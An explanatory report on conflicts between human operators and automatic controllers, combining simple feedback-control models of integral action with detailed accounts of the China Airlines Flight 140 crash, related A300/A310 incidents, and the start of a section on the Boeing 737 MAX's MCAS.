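# When the operator and the automation pursue opposite goals: how such conflicts arise and how to detect them

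## What an intent conflict is, and why a controller cancels a human input

A person in a smart home turns on a lamp because they want light, and the home's automation turns it off again to save energy. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, use this example of what they call an interaction conflict. They rate its intensity as high when the automation does the exact opposite of the person's command, and as low when it only moves a setting outside the range the person wanted. Their 324 online participants tried out a simulated smart home and accepted the automation less when it failed or contradicted them. Such conflicts are irritating in a home, but they can cause an accident in an aircraft or a car, where a person and an automatic controller also share control of one machine.

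The *operator* is the person acting on the system, such as a pilot, driver, remote operator or user. The *automation* is the controller or software agent acting on the same system. Much automation holds a measurable quantity, such as an aircraft's height or a car's position in its lane, at a *target value*. A *mode* is a setting that determines which targets the automation pursues. For example, an autopilot may hold a height in one mode and a rate of descent in another. *Authority* is how far the operator or the automation can move the system against the other's effort, or take control from the other. An *override* is an input the operator applies against the automation while the automation stays engaged.

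A *disturbance* is any influence on the controlled quantity that a controller is meant to counteract and that gives it no information about what its target should be. According to python-control's *Cruise control*, the main disturbances for a car's cruise control are changes in the slope of the road. The idea goes back to early cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) restates W. Ross Ashby's 1956 account, in which a disturbance is any condition in the environment that influences the system, and a regulator is the mechanism that compensates for it.

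*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) uses the standard diagram of a feedback controller, in which D stands for every influence on the measured quantity except the controller's own output. D therefore includes the operator's hand as well as the wind. A controller that measures only the quantity itself cannot distinguish the two, so it can oppose its user without any designer having decided that it should.

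### What counts as a conflict

This report uses the definition of conflict in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012), which defines an agent as in conflict with any other agent whose goals keep it from reaching one of its own. An *intent conflict* occurs when the two agents are in conflict while acting on the same system. The automation's "goal" can simply be a target value that a designer or the operator has entered.

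The definition is one-sided, because the automation can reach its target while the operator fails, and then only the operator has a conflict. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) reproduces a 1973 passage in which William Powers, who modelled human behaviour as a hierarchy of control systems, described the symmetrical case. Two control systems act on the same quantity but have different targets. Neither can remove its own error without causing one for the other, so their outputs must push in opposite directions. His example was two people who arrive at the same moment on opposite sides of a swinging door.

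Two agents with different targets for the same quantity conflict only if both are working on it at the same time. Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad (2025) describe a scheme common in chemical plants in which two controllers regulate the same quantity, each with its own actuator and target. The targets differ on purpose, but the scheme divides active control between the controllers, and plants use it to switch from one actuator to the other.

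### Faults, false beliefs and disputed facts

An intent conflict can arise when nothing is broken. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti et al., 2025), written for the Dutch road authorities, explains that engineers who assess cars already separate danger caused by failures from danger caused by systems that work as designed. Functional safety covers the first kind, and a separate standard covers the second. The energy-saving system that turns off the lamp is an example of the second kind.

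Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, lists four common causes of what he calls human-AI conflict (he counts any loop of sensor, controller and actuator as AI): sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage. His formula for the difference between what the machine observes and what the human observes contains only those four terms, so the difference is zero when everything is healthy. Wen accepts that actions can conflict without any difference in observation, but his mathematics starts from abnormality and so leaves out the simplest case, in which two healthy agents have different targets. His warning that faults often mask conflicts is more convincing. The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard example, because a faulty sensor reading activated software that pushed the nose down while the pilots were pulling it up. The software did what its specification required, and its opposition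 to the pilots' input was an intent conflict that the sensor fault had started.

*Mode confusion* is a false belief about the automation. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) defines it as a mismatch between the behaviour a user observes and the user's mental model of the system. The belief can be false for some time before anything looks odd. In a small example from the paper, the user's mental model lacks one of the machine's modes. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the user is surprised only at the fourth.

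Mode confusion can cause an intent conflict, but either can exist without the other. A driver who knows that lane keeping is on and steers against it is in conflict but not confused. The 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which Bredereke and Lankenau recount, is harder to classify. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been about 1,000 feet per minute. The automation was in a different descent mode, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night, in poor weather, with no view of the ground, and 87 people died. This was mode confusion, since the crew had entered the number themselves and believed that the aircraft was carrying out their plan. The automation's target did prevent them from flying the descent they wanted, which fits the bare definition of conflict, but the account does not describe them acting against the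 automation. An intent conflict would have begun only if they had noticed the steep descent and worked against it while the automation kept its target.

Intent conflicts are hardest to distinguish from disagreements over facts. In Wen's example of phantom braking, a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The driver and the car both want to travel without hitting anything, but they differ over whether the road is clear. At the pedals, this looks exactly like an intent conflict, because one agent is slowing the car while the other tries to keep it moving. A useful test is to imagine that both agents have the same correct information. If they would still oppose each other, the conflict is about intent; otherwise, it is about facts. The test does not settle every case, because "stop now" is also a goal of sorts, and for a second or two it does block the driver's goal. The classification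 therefore depends on the level at which the goals are described. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* treats intent as only one of five possible sources of conflict, alongside gathering information, processing it, making decisions and carrying out actions.

### A push that disappears

How does a controller come to cancel what a person does? The smallest model that shows it has two equations for the automation and one for the machine. Let y be the deviation of the controlled quantity from the automation's target, so that y = 0 is where the automation holds it. Two efforts act on it, the automation's u and the human push h, and the deviation changes at a rate equal to their sum:

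dy/dt = u + h

u = −2y − z

dz/dt = y

The term −2y is proportional control, which means the automation pushes back harder the further the quantity is from the target. The term z is a running total of past deviation. Using this total is called *integral action*, and it makes the controller keep increasing its effort until the deviation is gone.

With proportional control alone, a steady load normally leaves a steady error, as GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* shows for a motor shaft. Integral action is the standard way to remove this error. According to Caltech's *PID Control*, it guarantees that the output matches the target once the system has settled, which is what a driver wants from cruise control on a long hill.

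Now the operator starts to push, from rest, with a steady h = 3. Taking the rate of change of the first equation and substituting the other two gives

d²y/dt² + 2·dy/dt + y = 0

A steady push has no rate of change, so h has dropped out. It survives only in the starting conditions: y begins at 0 and moves off at 3 units per second. The solution is

y = 3t·exp(−t)

The deviation peaks at 3/e, about 1.1, after one second and then returns to zero, although the operator keeps pushing just as hard. The table covers the eight-second push and then the release.

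| Time (s) | Human push h | Deviation y | Stored effort z | Automation's effort u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.79 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.78 | −3.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.22 | 2.73 | −3.16 |
| 8 | 3, then released | 0.01 | 2.99 | −3.01 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.10 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

By the eighth second the quantity is back on the automation's target, and the automation is pushing with −3 against the operator's 3. Nearly all of that −3 comes from z, which does not vanish when the operator lets go. Starting from y = 0 and z = 3 with no human push, the deviation s seconds after release is −3s·exp(−s). This is the curve the push first produced, turned upside down, so letting go moves the quantity just as far in the direction opposite to the one the operator wanted.

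Without z, the control is u = −2y and the equation becomes dy/dt = −2y + 3, which settles where 2y = 3, at y = 1.5. The operator has to keep pushing to hold the quantity there, and on release it returns to zero without overshooting. Such a controller resists the push but partly yields to it, so the operator can feel and see that the push has an effect.

### When the human adds up error too

A steady push is a generous assumption. Someone who leans on a machine and sees no result may well push harder, and harder again, which amounts to integral action in a human arm. Suppose, then, that the operator aims for y = 10 with the same gains as the automation:

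h = 2(10 − y) + w

dw/dt = 10 − y

Adding the two efforts and differentiating as before gives d²y/dt² + 4·dy/dt + 2y = 10, whose resting point is y = 5, halfway between the two targets. The quantity rises to about 5.4 in a little over a second and then settles there. The automation still has an error of 5, and the operator has an error of 5 in the opposite direction, so z and w each grow by 5 units every second. After the initial transients die out, the automation's effort is −(10 + 5t) and the operator's is 10 + 5t. After ten seconds the efforts are −60 and 60, which sum to zero, and y is still 5.

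The equal gains make y settle midway between the two targets. If the operator added up error three times as fast, y would settle at 7.5, and both efforts would grow by 7.5 units a second. The efforts keep growing because of integral action, the adding up of error. If neither side used it, y would again settle at 5, but the efforts would stay fixed at −10 and 10.

The side whose effort reaches its limit first usually gives way. If the automation can push with at most 40 units, it reaches that limit after six seconds. From then on the operator is working against a constant load, which integral action overcomes. The quantity leaves 5, passes 9 within three seconds and approaches 10. Meanwhile z keeps accumulating to no effect, which control engineers call windup and guard against even in an ordinary cruise control. Without such a guard, the full 40 units act unopposed when the operator lets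 go, and the quantity shoots back well past the automation's target.

Powers observed that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the result of conflict. The model shows the same effect. When the automation is ten times as fast, with gains of 20 and 100 instead of 2 and 1, a steady push of 3 moves the quantity by at most 0.11. If the operator has the same gains, the two efforts grow by 500 units a second. Human muscles don't have gains this high, but a second automatic controller might.

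### Where to look for it

An intent conflict can be hard to detect because the outcome can look calm. A recording of y alone would show a small bump in the case of the steady push, and a flat line at 5 while the two efforts climb. Kennaway simulated a simple integrating controller for 1,000 seconds against a slowly and randomly varying disturbance, then computed the correlations between the variables. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled quantity was 0.043, which in his set-up is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999. The controller's output therefore tracked, with the opposite sign, almost exactly what someone or something was doing to the machine, while the quantity people watch carried almost no trace of it.

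His controller was very fast compared with the disturbance. A slower one would let more of the disturbance through, as the bump of 1.1 shows, but in both cases the evidence of a conflict is in the efforts. Tessier and Dehais call such a sign a *conflict marker*, and two opposed forces on one control are the obvious candidate.

Two controllers can, however, push against each other while pursuing the same goal. In GlobalSpec's textbook example, two motors drive one shaft, each with its own integral action and both with the same target speed. A brief measurement error in one controller shifts the balance of torques, and afterwards one motor carries much more of the load while the other brakes, although the shaft still turns at the right speed. This happens because each controller keeps its own running total of the speed error, and nothing forces the two totals to agree. The remedy is to use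 a single integrator to drive both motors. A detector that measured only the torques would wrongly report a conflict of intent here, so it also needs to compare the two sides' goals.

### Four ways to handle an opposing input

The cases in the following sections differ most in how the machine responds to an input that opposes its target. The responses fall into four types. This is a working classification, made for comparison and not taken from any single source.

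A controller with integral action can *cancel* a human input. It raises its effort until the input has no lasting effect, and it keeps the stored effort afterwards. The autopilot of China Airlines Flight 140, which crashed at Nagoya, did something close to this when it trimmed the aircraft against the pilot.

The automation can also *ignore* the input, so that the operator's effort never reaches the controlled quantity. In the model this means deleting h from the first equation. The automation then has nothing to counteract and builds up no opposing correction. While pushing, the operator may find it hard to tell whether the automation is ignoring the input or cancelling it. On release, the machine lurches only if the automation was cancelling the input.

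With proportional control and no running total, the machine will *resist and then resume*. The operator's push has an effect (1.5 units in the example) only while it lasts, and then the machine returns to its old target. This suits an operator who wants a brief departure from the target, but one who wants a lasting change has to keep pushing indefinitely.

Finally, the machine can *yield and revise its target*, treating the input as evidence that it was aiming for the wrong thing. The input is then no longer a disturbance in the sense defined above, because the controller learns from it. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, simulated a simple version in which a human and an automation steer one point across a plane towards goals 0.6 units apart, and the machine acts on the average of their commands. If both goals stay fixed, the commands oppose each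 other indefinitely. If the automation shifts its goal a little towards the human's at each step, the goals converge and the opposition fades.

Varga and colleagues tie the size of that shift to a conflict index, calculated from how far the two commands point in opposite directions and how much they differ in strength. The link is weaker than it looks because the formula keeps the index from falling below one half. With their settings, the automation therefore closes between 1 and 2 per cent of the remaining gap at every step, whether or not the two sides are opposed. The simulation also gives the automation the human's goal directly, whereas a real machine that detects a push has to work out whether it came from a person and, if so, which new target the person had in mind.

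None of the four is right in every case. *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* points out that conflict is a nuisance when the human is right, but desirable when the machine is right, because its opposition may warn the operator or prevent a mistake. For example, a lane-keeping system should not immediately yield to a driver who has fallen asleep against the wheel.

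## China Airlines Flight 140: an autopilot that trimmed against the pilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R with 271 people on board stalled while trying to land at Nagoya and crashed near the start of the runway. Seven survived. The weather did not contribute to the crash, and Japan's investigators found no contributing failure in the aircraft. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer had been pushing the nose down while the autopilot moved a larger tail surface to bring it up.

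### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

The horizontal stabilizer and the elevators control an aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and on the A300 all of it can pivot. The elevators are flaps along its rear edge, which a pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column.

The pilot or the autopilot turns the stabilizer until the elevators line up with it and the force on the control column disappears, so that the pilot doesn't have to hold a steady push for an entire approach. This slow adjustment is called *trim*. In manual flight the pilot trims with switches on the column, and when the autopilot is on, an automatic function trims instead.

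The elevators respond quickly but have less power than the stabilizer. The stabilizer's area, including the elevators, is about three times that of the elevators alone, and the commission noted that each degree of stabilizer has a considerably greater effect than each degree of elevator. A pilot using the elevators can therefore overcome the stabilizer at first, but not once it has moved far enough. A rapid increase in thrust also pitches the nose up, because the A300's engines hang below its wings.

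Automatic trim works much like the integral action in the previous section's model, but it stores its accumulated correction in the position of the stabilizer, which stays where it is when the autopilot disconnects.

The table shows the main stages of the accident. Heights are barometric, and 500 feet on this scale was about 360 feet above the ground.

| Local time | Height (feet) | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Event |
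|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 | 5.3° | 0–1° | First officer triggers the go lever |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 | 5.3° | 3.5° | Both autopilots engage in go-around mode |
| 20:14:37 | 880 | 12.3° | 8.5° | Stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit |
| 20:14:49 | 700 | 12.3° | not given | First officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | 570 | 12.3° | 9.9° | Stall protection raises the thrust |
| 20:15:03 | about 500 | 12.3° | near limit | Captain takes over |
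| 20:15:11 | 600 | 12.3° | near limit | Captain abandons the landing |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 | 7.4° | not given | Stalled aircraft begins to fall |
| 20:15:45 | ground | | | Impact |

### The go lever

The first officer switched off both autopilots and flew the approach by hand. Two and a half minutes later, at 20:14:05, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around). The lever sits below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction a pilot pulls to reduce thrust. The commission concluded that normal handling of the thrust lever could trigger it.

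Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off at 1,040 feet, above the path to the runway. The flight director, which calculates the guidance that a pilot or autopilot follows, changed to go-around mode. Its targets in this mode were a wings-level climb at 10 knots above the selected speed.

A warning sounded after four seconds, and a second later the captain told the first officer that he had triggered the go lever. The captain then told him to "disengage it", most likely meaning the go-around mode. Both pilots still wanted to land. The autopilots were off, so only the automatic thrust was hindering the landing, and the first officer seems to have switched it off within seconds.

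### Thirty-one seconds of opposed control

At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot did it or whether the other knew. Whoever engaged them was probably trying to get back to the descent path by selecting landing mode and letting the autopilots fly it.

The autopilots instead engaged in go-around mode, which the flight director was already in. The landing-mode button could not cancel this mode. To leave it completely, the crew had to select another vertical mode and another lateral mode, but the commission inferred that they had tried only the landing-mode button. The first officer was already pushing on the column when the autopilots engaged, so he was opposing their target from the start.

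In go-around mode, a strong enough push released the elevators from the autopilot's control, but the autopilot kept control of the automatic trim. The elevators followed the first officer, while the stabilizer began to move nose-up two seconds after engagement and moved seven degrees in 17 seconds. The autopilot's logic for this mode did not treat the push as a sign that the pilots wanted to land. The aircraft was not following the go-around path, and the trim moved to bring it back to that path.

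For a while, pushing also seemed to work. The first officer reduced thrust, the nose came down to 1.2 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft started to descend at about 20:14:26. Four seconds later the nose began to rise again as the stabilizer's effect exceeded that of the elevators. But the aircraft was still descending at about 1,000 feet per minute and getting closer to the correct path when the stabilizer reached its limit. The commission thought the captain was judging the approach by looking out at the runway, and from that view this would have looked like a recovery.

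Each pilot had only part of the information. The captain could read the mode display, and he pointed out at 20:14:30 and again at 20:14:45 that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but he could not feel the force on the first officer's control column. The first officer did not tell him how strong it was, or that he had failed to change the mode. The first officer pressed the trim switch three times, presumably to relieve the load, but the switches were designed not to work while the autopilots were engaged.

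Neither pilot seems to have known what the stabilizer was doing. The aircraft had two trim indicators and two trim wheels that turned with the stabilizer, but they were on the pedestal between the seats, outside the pilots' forward view, and the cockpit was dark. The mode display had shown the pilots the automation's goal, but nothing effectively alerted them to how far the automation had already moved the stabilizer to achieve it.

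The commission offered three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. He may also have believed that a pilot could safely override the autopilot, because he had previously flown the Boeing 747. The A300 could have reinforced this last belief, since it let pilots help the autopilot with small inputs while it was capturing the approach path, but this was a separate function that was unavailable in go-around mode.

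### The trim left behind

The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49, at about 700 feet. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The autopilots were no longer flying toward a target, but the stabilizer was still at 12.3 degrees nose-up.

At 570 feet another automatic function activated. It applies maximum thrust to prevent a stall when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. At Nagoya the extra thrust forced the nose up further, to 18 degrees. The first officer had eased his push slightly a few seconds earlier, but the commission judged that the function would have activated sooner or later anyway.

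The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the column fully forward. He also reduced the thrust, probably because he still meant to land. The nose kept rising, and he asked, "What's the matter with this?" Eight seconds after taking over, he gave up the landing and applied full thrust. He now wanted to climb away, which had been the autopilots' target, and no autopilot was engaged, so the conflict was over. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-up, and the added thrust pitched the nose up further.

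The trim switches now worked, but the captain used them only in short presses, and the stabilizer came back only 1.4 degrees in eight seconds. The commission took this as a sign that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees above the horizon, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the go lever. All 15 crew members and 249 of the 256 passengers died.

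### Why the push did not disconnect the autopilot

In nearly every other mode, the first officer's push would have switched the autopilots off. Airbus built the aircraft with a function that disconnected them when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column in pitch, except in go-around mode and the final phase of landing mode.

In the excluded modes, a coupling between the autopilot's actuator and the elevators gave way if the pilot pushed or pulled hard enough. A manual page in the full edition of the Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), gives the necessary force as about 20 kilograms for a push and 46 for a pull. The autopilot stayed engaged and took back control of the elevators when the pilot let go. The page describes this override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, and an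 Airbus bulletin to crews calls it a safety device required by the authorities.

The arrangement makes some sense for a brief autopilot fault, since the pilot can overpower a sudden wrong movement without losing the autopilot close to the ground. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, the design rested on the assumption that crews would not make prolonged or continuous inputs while the automatic system was engaged. The automatic trim made this assumption critical, because the longer a pilot pushed, the further the stabilizer moved the other way.

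On the manual's override page, Airbus had warned that the autopilot would keep trimming against the pilot and that a "risk of out of trim is real and may lead to a hazardous situation". The commission found this advice hard to use. The manual offered override as protection against a faulty autopilot but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, and it gave no way to tell the two situations apart. A crew whose autopilot is correctly following an unwanted mode may well think it is faulty.

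A warning tone could have alerted the pilots to the trim movement. The A300-600 had one, the "whooler", which sounded when the stabilizer moved continuously. During development it worked in both manual and automatic flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority then asked for it to be reduced during automatic landings, when it sounded too much. In response, Airbus removed it completely whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous tone would have made the Nagoya crew suspect that something was wrong.

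The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots had protections against this conflict. Depending on the aircraft, the autopilot disconnected when the pilot applied force to the column, used the trim switch or commanded a different elevator position from the autopilot. Some designs cut off electric trim when the pilot moved the column against it. These protections worked at every height, including in landing and go-around modes. The NTSB concluded that the A300 and the smaller A310 differed significantly from other large airliners in this respect.

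### How much was the crew's doing?

The commission listed twelve causal factors. Five concern only the crew's actions and awareness, including the captain's late takeover and the pilots' poor coordination. Two more involve both the crew and a weakness in design or documentation, namely the position of the go lever and the unclear manual. The remaining five concern the stabilizer's movement against the elevators, the missing warning, the stall protection, the aircraft's unmodified computers, and the failure of Airbus and the French authority to make the modification compulsory.

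According to the FAA case study, the Japanese investigation focused mainly on crew error. That is a one-sided summary of this list, although the case against the crew is serious. The captain recognised the mode within five seconds but did not make sure it had changed. Either pilot could have disconnected both autopilots with a button on the control column, but neither did for 31 seconds. The manual also included an instruction not to work against an engaged autopilot.

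Their training had prepared them poorly for this. China Airlines had used a report on an earlier incident to train its crews, but it did so before these two pilots joined the A300-600R fleet. An instructor's check sheet from the first officer's simulator course had a mark beside an exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the commission could not find out what he had practised. The captain's check sheet did not include the exercise, and French and Taiwanese participants in the investigation said the simulator he trained in did not reproduce this kind of override. The commission could not determine whether the simulator's limitation had any bearing on the accident.

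Crew error explains much of why the conflict lasted so long and why the recovery failed, but it explains less of why the conflict was possible at all. The commission considered the modified computers would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft from getting out of trim. The NTSB thought either a disconnection or an alert about the moving stabilizer would probably have prevented the accident. Three earlier incidents support this view, because other crews had pushed against an autopilot that was trimming the other way.

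### 1985, Helsinki and Moscow

In the first incident, on 1 March 1985, an A300-600 reached the height its crew had selected, and the autopilot began holding it. The crew evidently thought the autopilot was off and pushed on the controls to continue the descent. The stabilizer moved to its nose-up limit. When the crew added thrust to recover lost speed, the nose rose to 24 degrees. Another mode change then made the automatic trim bring the stabilizer back. According to the account the commission took from Airbus, the captain finally took over and trimmed by hand, which disconnected the autopilot.

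Airbus responded with the 15-kilogram disconnection, which the French authority approved in March 1988. The change would have prevented a repeat of the 1985 incident, in which the autopilot was holding altitude, but it did not apply in go-around mode, in which the next two incidents occurred.

At Helsinki on 9 January 1989, the captain of an older A300 triggered the go levers by accident, much as the first officer did at Nagoya. He pushed on the column for ten seconds to spare the passengers an abrupt climb. According to the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the stabilizer moved from 5.5 to 8 degrees nose-up. Then either the autopilot disconnected without the crew noticing or they disconnected it themselves. The extra 2.5 degrees of trim was enough that when the captain later applied go-around thrust, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. The crew recovered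 by trimming the stabilizer back.

The conflict was narrower at Moscow on 11 February 1991. Air traffic control had ordered an Interflug A310 to go around, so the crew intended to climb and the autopilot was set to climb. But the pilot thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward to limit the climb. The autopilot kept following its own target and trimmed the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up while the pilot held the elevators at 14 degrees nose-down.

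Pilots could disconnect this aircraft's autopilot by applying force to the controls, but go-around mode blocked this. As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot switched to altitude-capture mode, which removed the block. Because the pilot was still pushing, the autopilot disconnected. He suddenly had manual control of an aircraft with high thrust and its stabilizer at an extreme position. According to the FAA, pitch peaked at about 88 degrees and speed fell to 30 knots.

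The aircraft repeatedly stalled, dived and climbed steeply again. The FAA counts four of these cycles, while the BEA mentions three stalls. The crew still believed the autopilot was on. They recovered by reducing thrust, and the FAA adds that they also unintentionally activated the nose-down trim.

| Event | Autopilot's target | What the crew wanted | Stabilizer, nose-up | Highest pitch | Lowest speed |
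|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | hold a height | descend further | at its limit | 24° | 119 knots |
| Helsinki, 1989 | go around | a gentler path | 8° | 35.5° | 94 knots |
| Moscow, 1991 | go around | a shallower climb | 12° | 88° | 30 knots |
| Nagoya, 1994 | go around | land | 12.3° | 53° | below 75 knots |

The Moscow incident shows why disconnecting the autopilot isn't enough if it happens late. The detector worked as specified, but only after the stabilizer had moved almost all the way. Disconnection then stopped the automatic trim that had been moving the stabilizer, and left the crew to correct a problem they did not know about. In 1985, the autopilot was still engaged when its mode changed, so its automatic trim reversed much of the stabilizer's movement. After a long conflict, a safe handover has to include the trim as well as the controls.

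### A modification that could wait

Airbus added its caution about override to the manual in January 1991, two years after Helsinki. On 24 June 1993 it issued a service bulletin telling airlines about a modification to the flight control computers. The modified computers would disconnect the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode too, if the aircraft was above 400 feet.

Airbus classed the bulletin as "recommended", a step below "mandatory", and according to the FAA it cited operational benefits or passenger comfort. China Airlines decided that the work was not urgent and planned to modify each computer when it next needed repair. The plan had some basis, since the airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992 and at that rate could have modified all twelve in its six aircraft in about a year and a half. But it sent none for repair between the bulletin and the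 accident.

The commission blamed much of this on how Airbus had presented the problem. Airbus had sent operators summaries of the three incidents without adequately explaining the technical background they shared. An airline that read about a go-around at Helsinki and a series of stalls at Moscow could easily have missed that both came from the same control logic. The commission also criticised the French authority for not making the modification compulsory sooner.

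### Fifteen kilograms as a detector

A force threshold is a simple way to detect conflict, since a pilot who pushes hard against an engaged autopilot probably wants something different from what it is doing. It works regardless of the pilot's reasons and without the pilot having to find a button under stress. Its usefulness depends on the force at which it trips and the modes in which it works.

If the disconnect threshold is too high, the trim has time to build up. At Nagoya's rate, each extra second of conflict added about 0.4 degrees of stabilizer, and at Helsinki 2.5 degrees proved dangerous. The threshold should also be lower than the force needed to move the elevators against the autopilot. Otherwise the pilot can hold the elevators one way while the autopilot trims the other way. The A300 meets this condition, at least for a push, because the autopilot disconnects at 15 kilograms and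 overriding it takes about 20. In the original go-around mode, the pilot could override the autopilot at about 20 kilograms, but the 15-kilogram disconnect did not apply. The first officer at Nagoya had moved the elevators against the autopilots, so he was probably pushing hard enough that a 15-kilogram threshold would have disconnected them almost as soon as they engaged.

A threshold that is too low would disconnect the autopilot unintentionally. Pilots of this aircraft were allowed to press on the column to help the autopilot capture the approach path, and a very sensitive threshold would have made that function useless. An accidental knock could also leave the aircraft without an autopilot close to the ground. The A300 sounded an alarm and lit a red warning when its autopilot disconnected, yet the Helsinki crew may have missed a disconnection, and the Moscow crew did not realise that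 their autopilot had disconnected.

Force on the controls also doesn't show who applied it or whether that person meant to take control. In March 1994, a month before Nagoya, the captain of an A310 over Siberia let his son sit in a pilot's seat and turn the control wheel. The BEA recounts that this overrode the autopilot and the aircraft rolled more and more steeply. The pilots did not at first understand why. The aircraft crashed, killing all 75 people on board. A system that yields to force therefore needs to clearly alert the crew when it does.

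With Airbus's modification, a pilot below 400 feet could still override the elevators without disconnecting the autopilot in the final phase of landing mode or in go-around mode. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs and that the forces would not get very high before touchdown. The NTSB feared that the stabilizer could still reach its limit before landing. Rough arithmetic supports that concern, since the last 400 feet of a normal approach take about half a minute and the Nagoya stabilizer needed only 17 seconds.

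The commission saw a similar risk in a go-around begun at low height, where a pilot who held the nose down would again cause the autopilot to trim nose-up. Under the modified logic, the autopilot would disconnect as the aircraft climbed through 400 feet with the pilot still pushing. This would repeat the Moscow sequence, but with less time for the trim to build up.

Another detector could compare the positions of the stabilizer and the elevators. In trimmed flight the elevators lie close to the line of the stabilizer, so a stabilizer that keeps moving nose-up while the elevators move nose-down is good evidence of a conflict. The aircraft's data recorder stored both positions, but no warning on the A300-600 compared them. The Boeing and Douglas designs that stopped the trim when the pilot moved the column against it made this kind of comparison. Stopping the trim directly prevents the most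 dangerous consequence, even if the autopilot stays engaged.

### Directives and the present rule

Nine days after the accident, Airbus sent a notice in which it told operators never to keep changing the flight path by hand while the autopilot was connected, and to expect an out-of-trim aircraft if they disconnected the autopilot after overriding it. The Moscow crew had needed essentially the same information three years earlier.

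Taiwan's aviation authority ordered China Airlines to modify its aircraft promptly, and the airline finished the work by 7 September 1994. In August, France issued an airworthiness directive, a compulsory order to aircraft operators, and gave them 24 months to comply. The American directive took effect in November and allowed only 60 days. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that Airbus reclassified its bulletin as mandatory in December.

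The NTSB had asked for more in its letter of 31 August. It wanted recurrent training on the danger of opposing the autopilot, a disconnection that worked at any height and in any mode, and an alert whenever the stabilizer moved, whatever had commanded it. The exception below 400 feet did not meet the second request, and it still appears on an April 1995 page of the modified aircraft's manual.

An incident near Paris that September showed that automatic thrust could also work against the crew. The pilots of an A310 approaching Orly had switched off the autopilot and were flying by hand with automatic thrust engaged. When they extended the flaps slightly above the permitted speed, a protective function changed the mode and the thrust increased. The crew pushed the nose down to counter this. The stabilizer then moved to its nose-up limit, and when the thrust surged again, the nose rose to 59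 degrees. The crew regained control at about 800 feet.

In January 1995 the BEA grouped Orly, Nagoya, Helsinki and Moscow with three other events, including Air France Flight 072, in which a pilot held the thrust levers back against automatic thrust. It recommended a study of how to preserve the pilot's priority over automatic systems in all circumstances. When the pilot and the automation contradicted each other, the automation could disconnect, the cockpit could display a clear message, or both. The message is useful as a second line of defence because a false alarm does less harm than an unwanted disconnection, so designers can make the message more sensitive.

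Nagoya and similar accidents led the US FAA to re-examine how it certified autopilots. In 1994 it set up a team to study how crews and cockpit automation work together. One of the problems the team identified was that pilots and autopilots could interact in ways that put aircraft dangerously out of trim. In 1999 the agency issued a policy on improving crews' awareness while the autopilot is operating. It later replaced the policy with an advisory circular, AC 25.1329-1B, which accompanies the revised rule on flight guidance systems in transport aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329.

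## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim that returned after each correction

At Nagoya, the crew were working against an autopilot that one of them had engaged. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, were flying Boeing 737 MAX aircraft by hand, with the autopilot off, when an automatic function began to trim the nose down. They could stop it by using a switch to trim the other way, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

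### A function for the feel of the column

The automatic trim function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) traces the need for MCAS to the engines, which are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and further forward. In a few unusual situations, such as a tight turn or the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column lighter to pull than US rules allow. MCAS trimmed the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise it further. The FAA describes MCAS as a function for the feel of the column, although Euronews (2019) called it an anti-stall system.

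MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold that depended on speed. The aircraft has a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle, and MCAS relied on just one of them.

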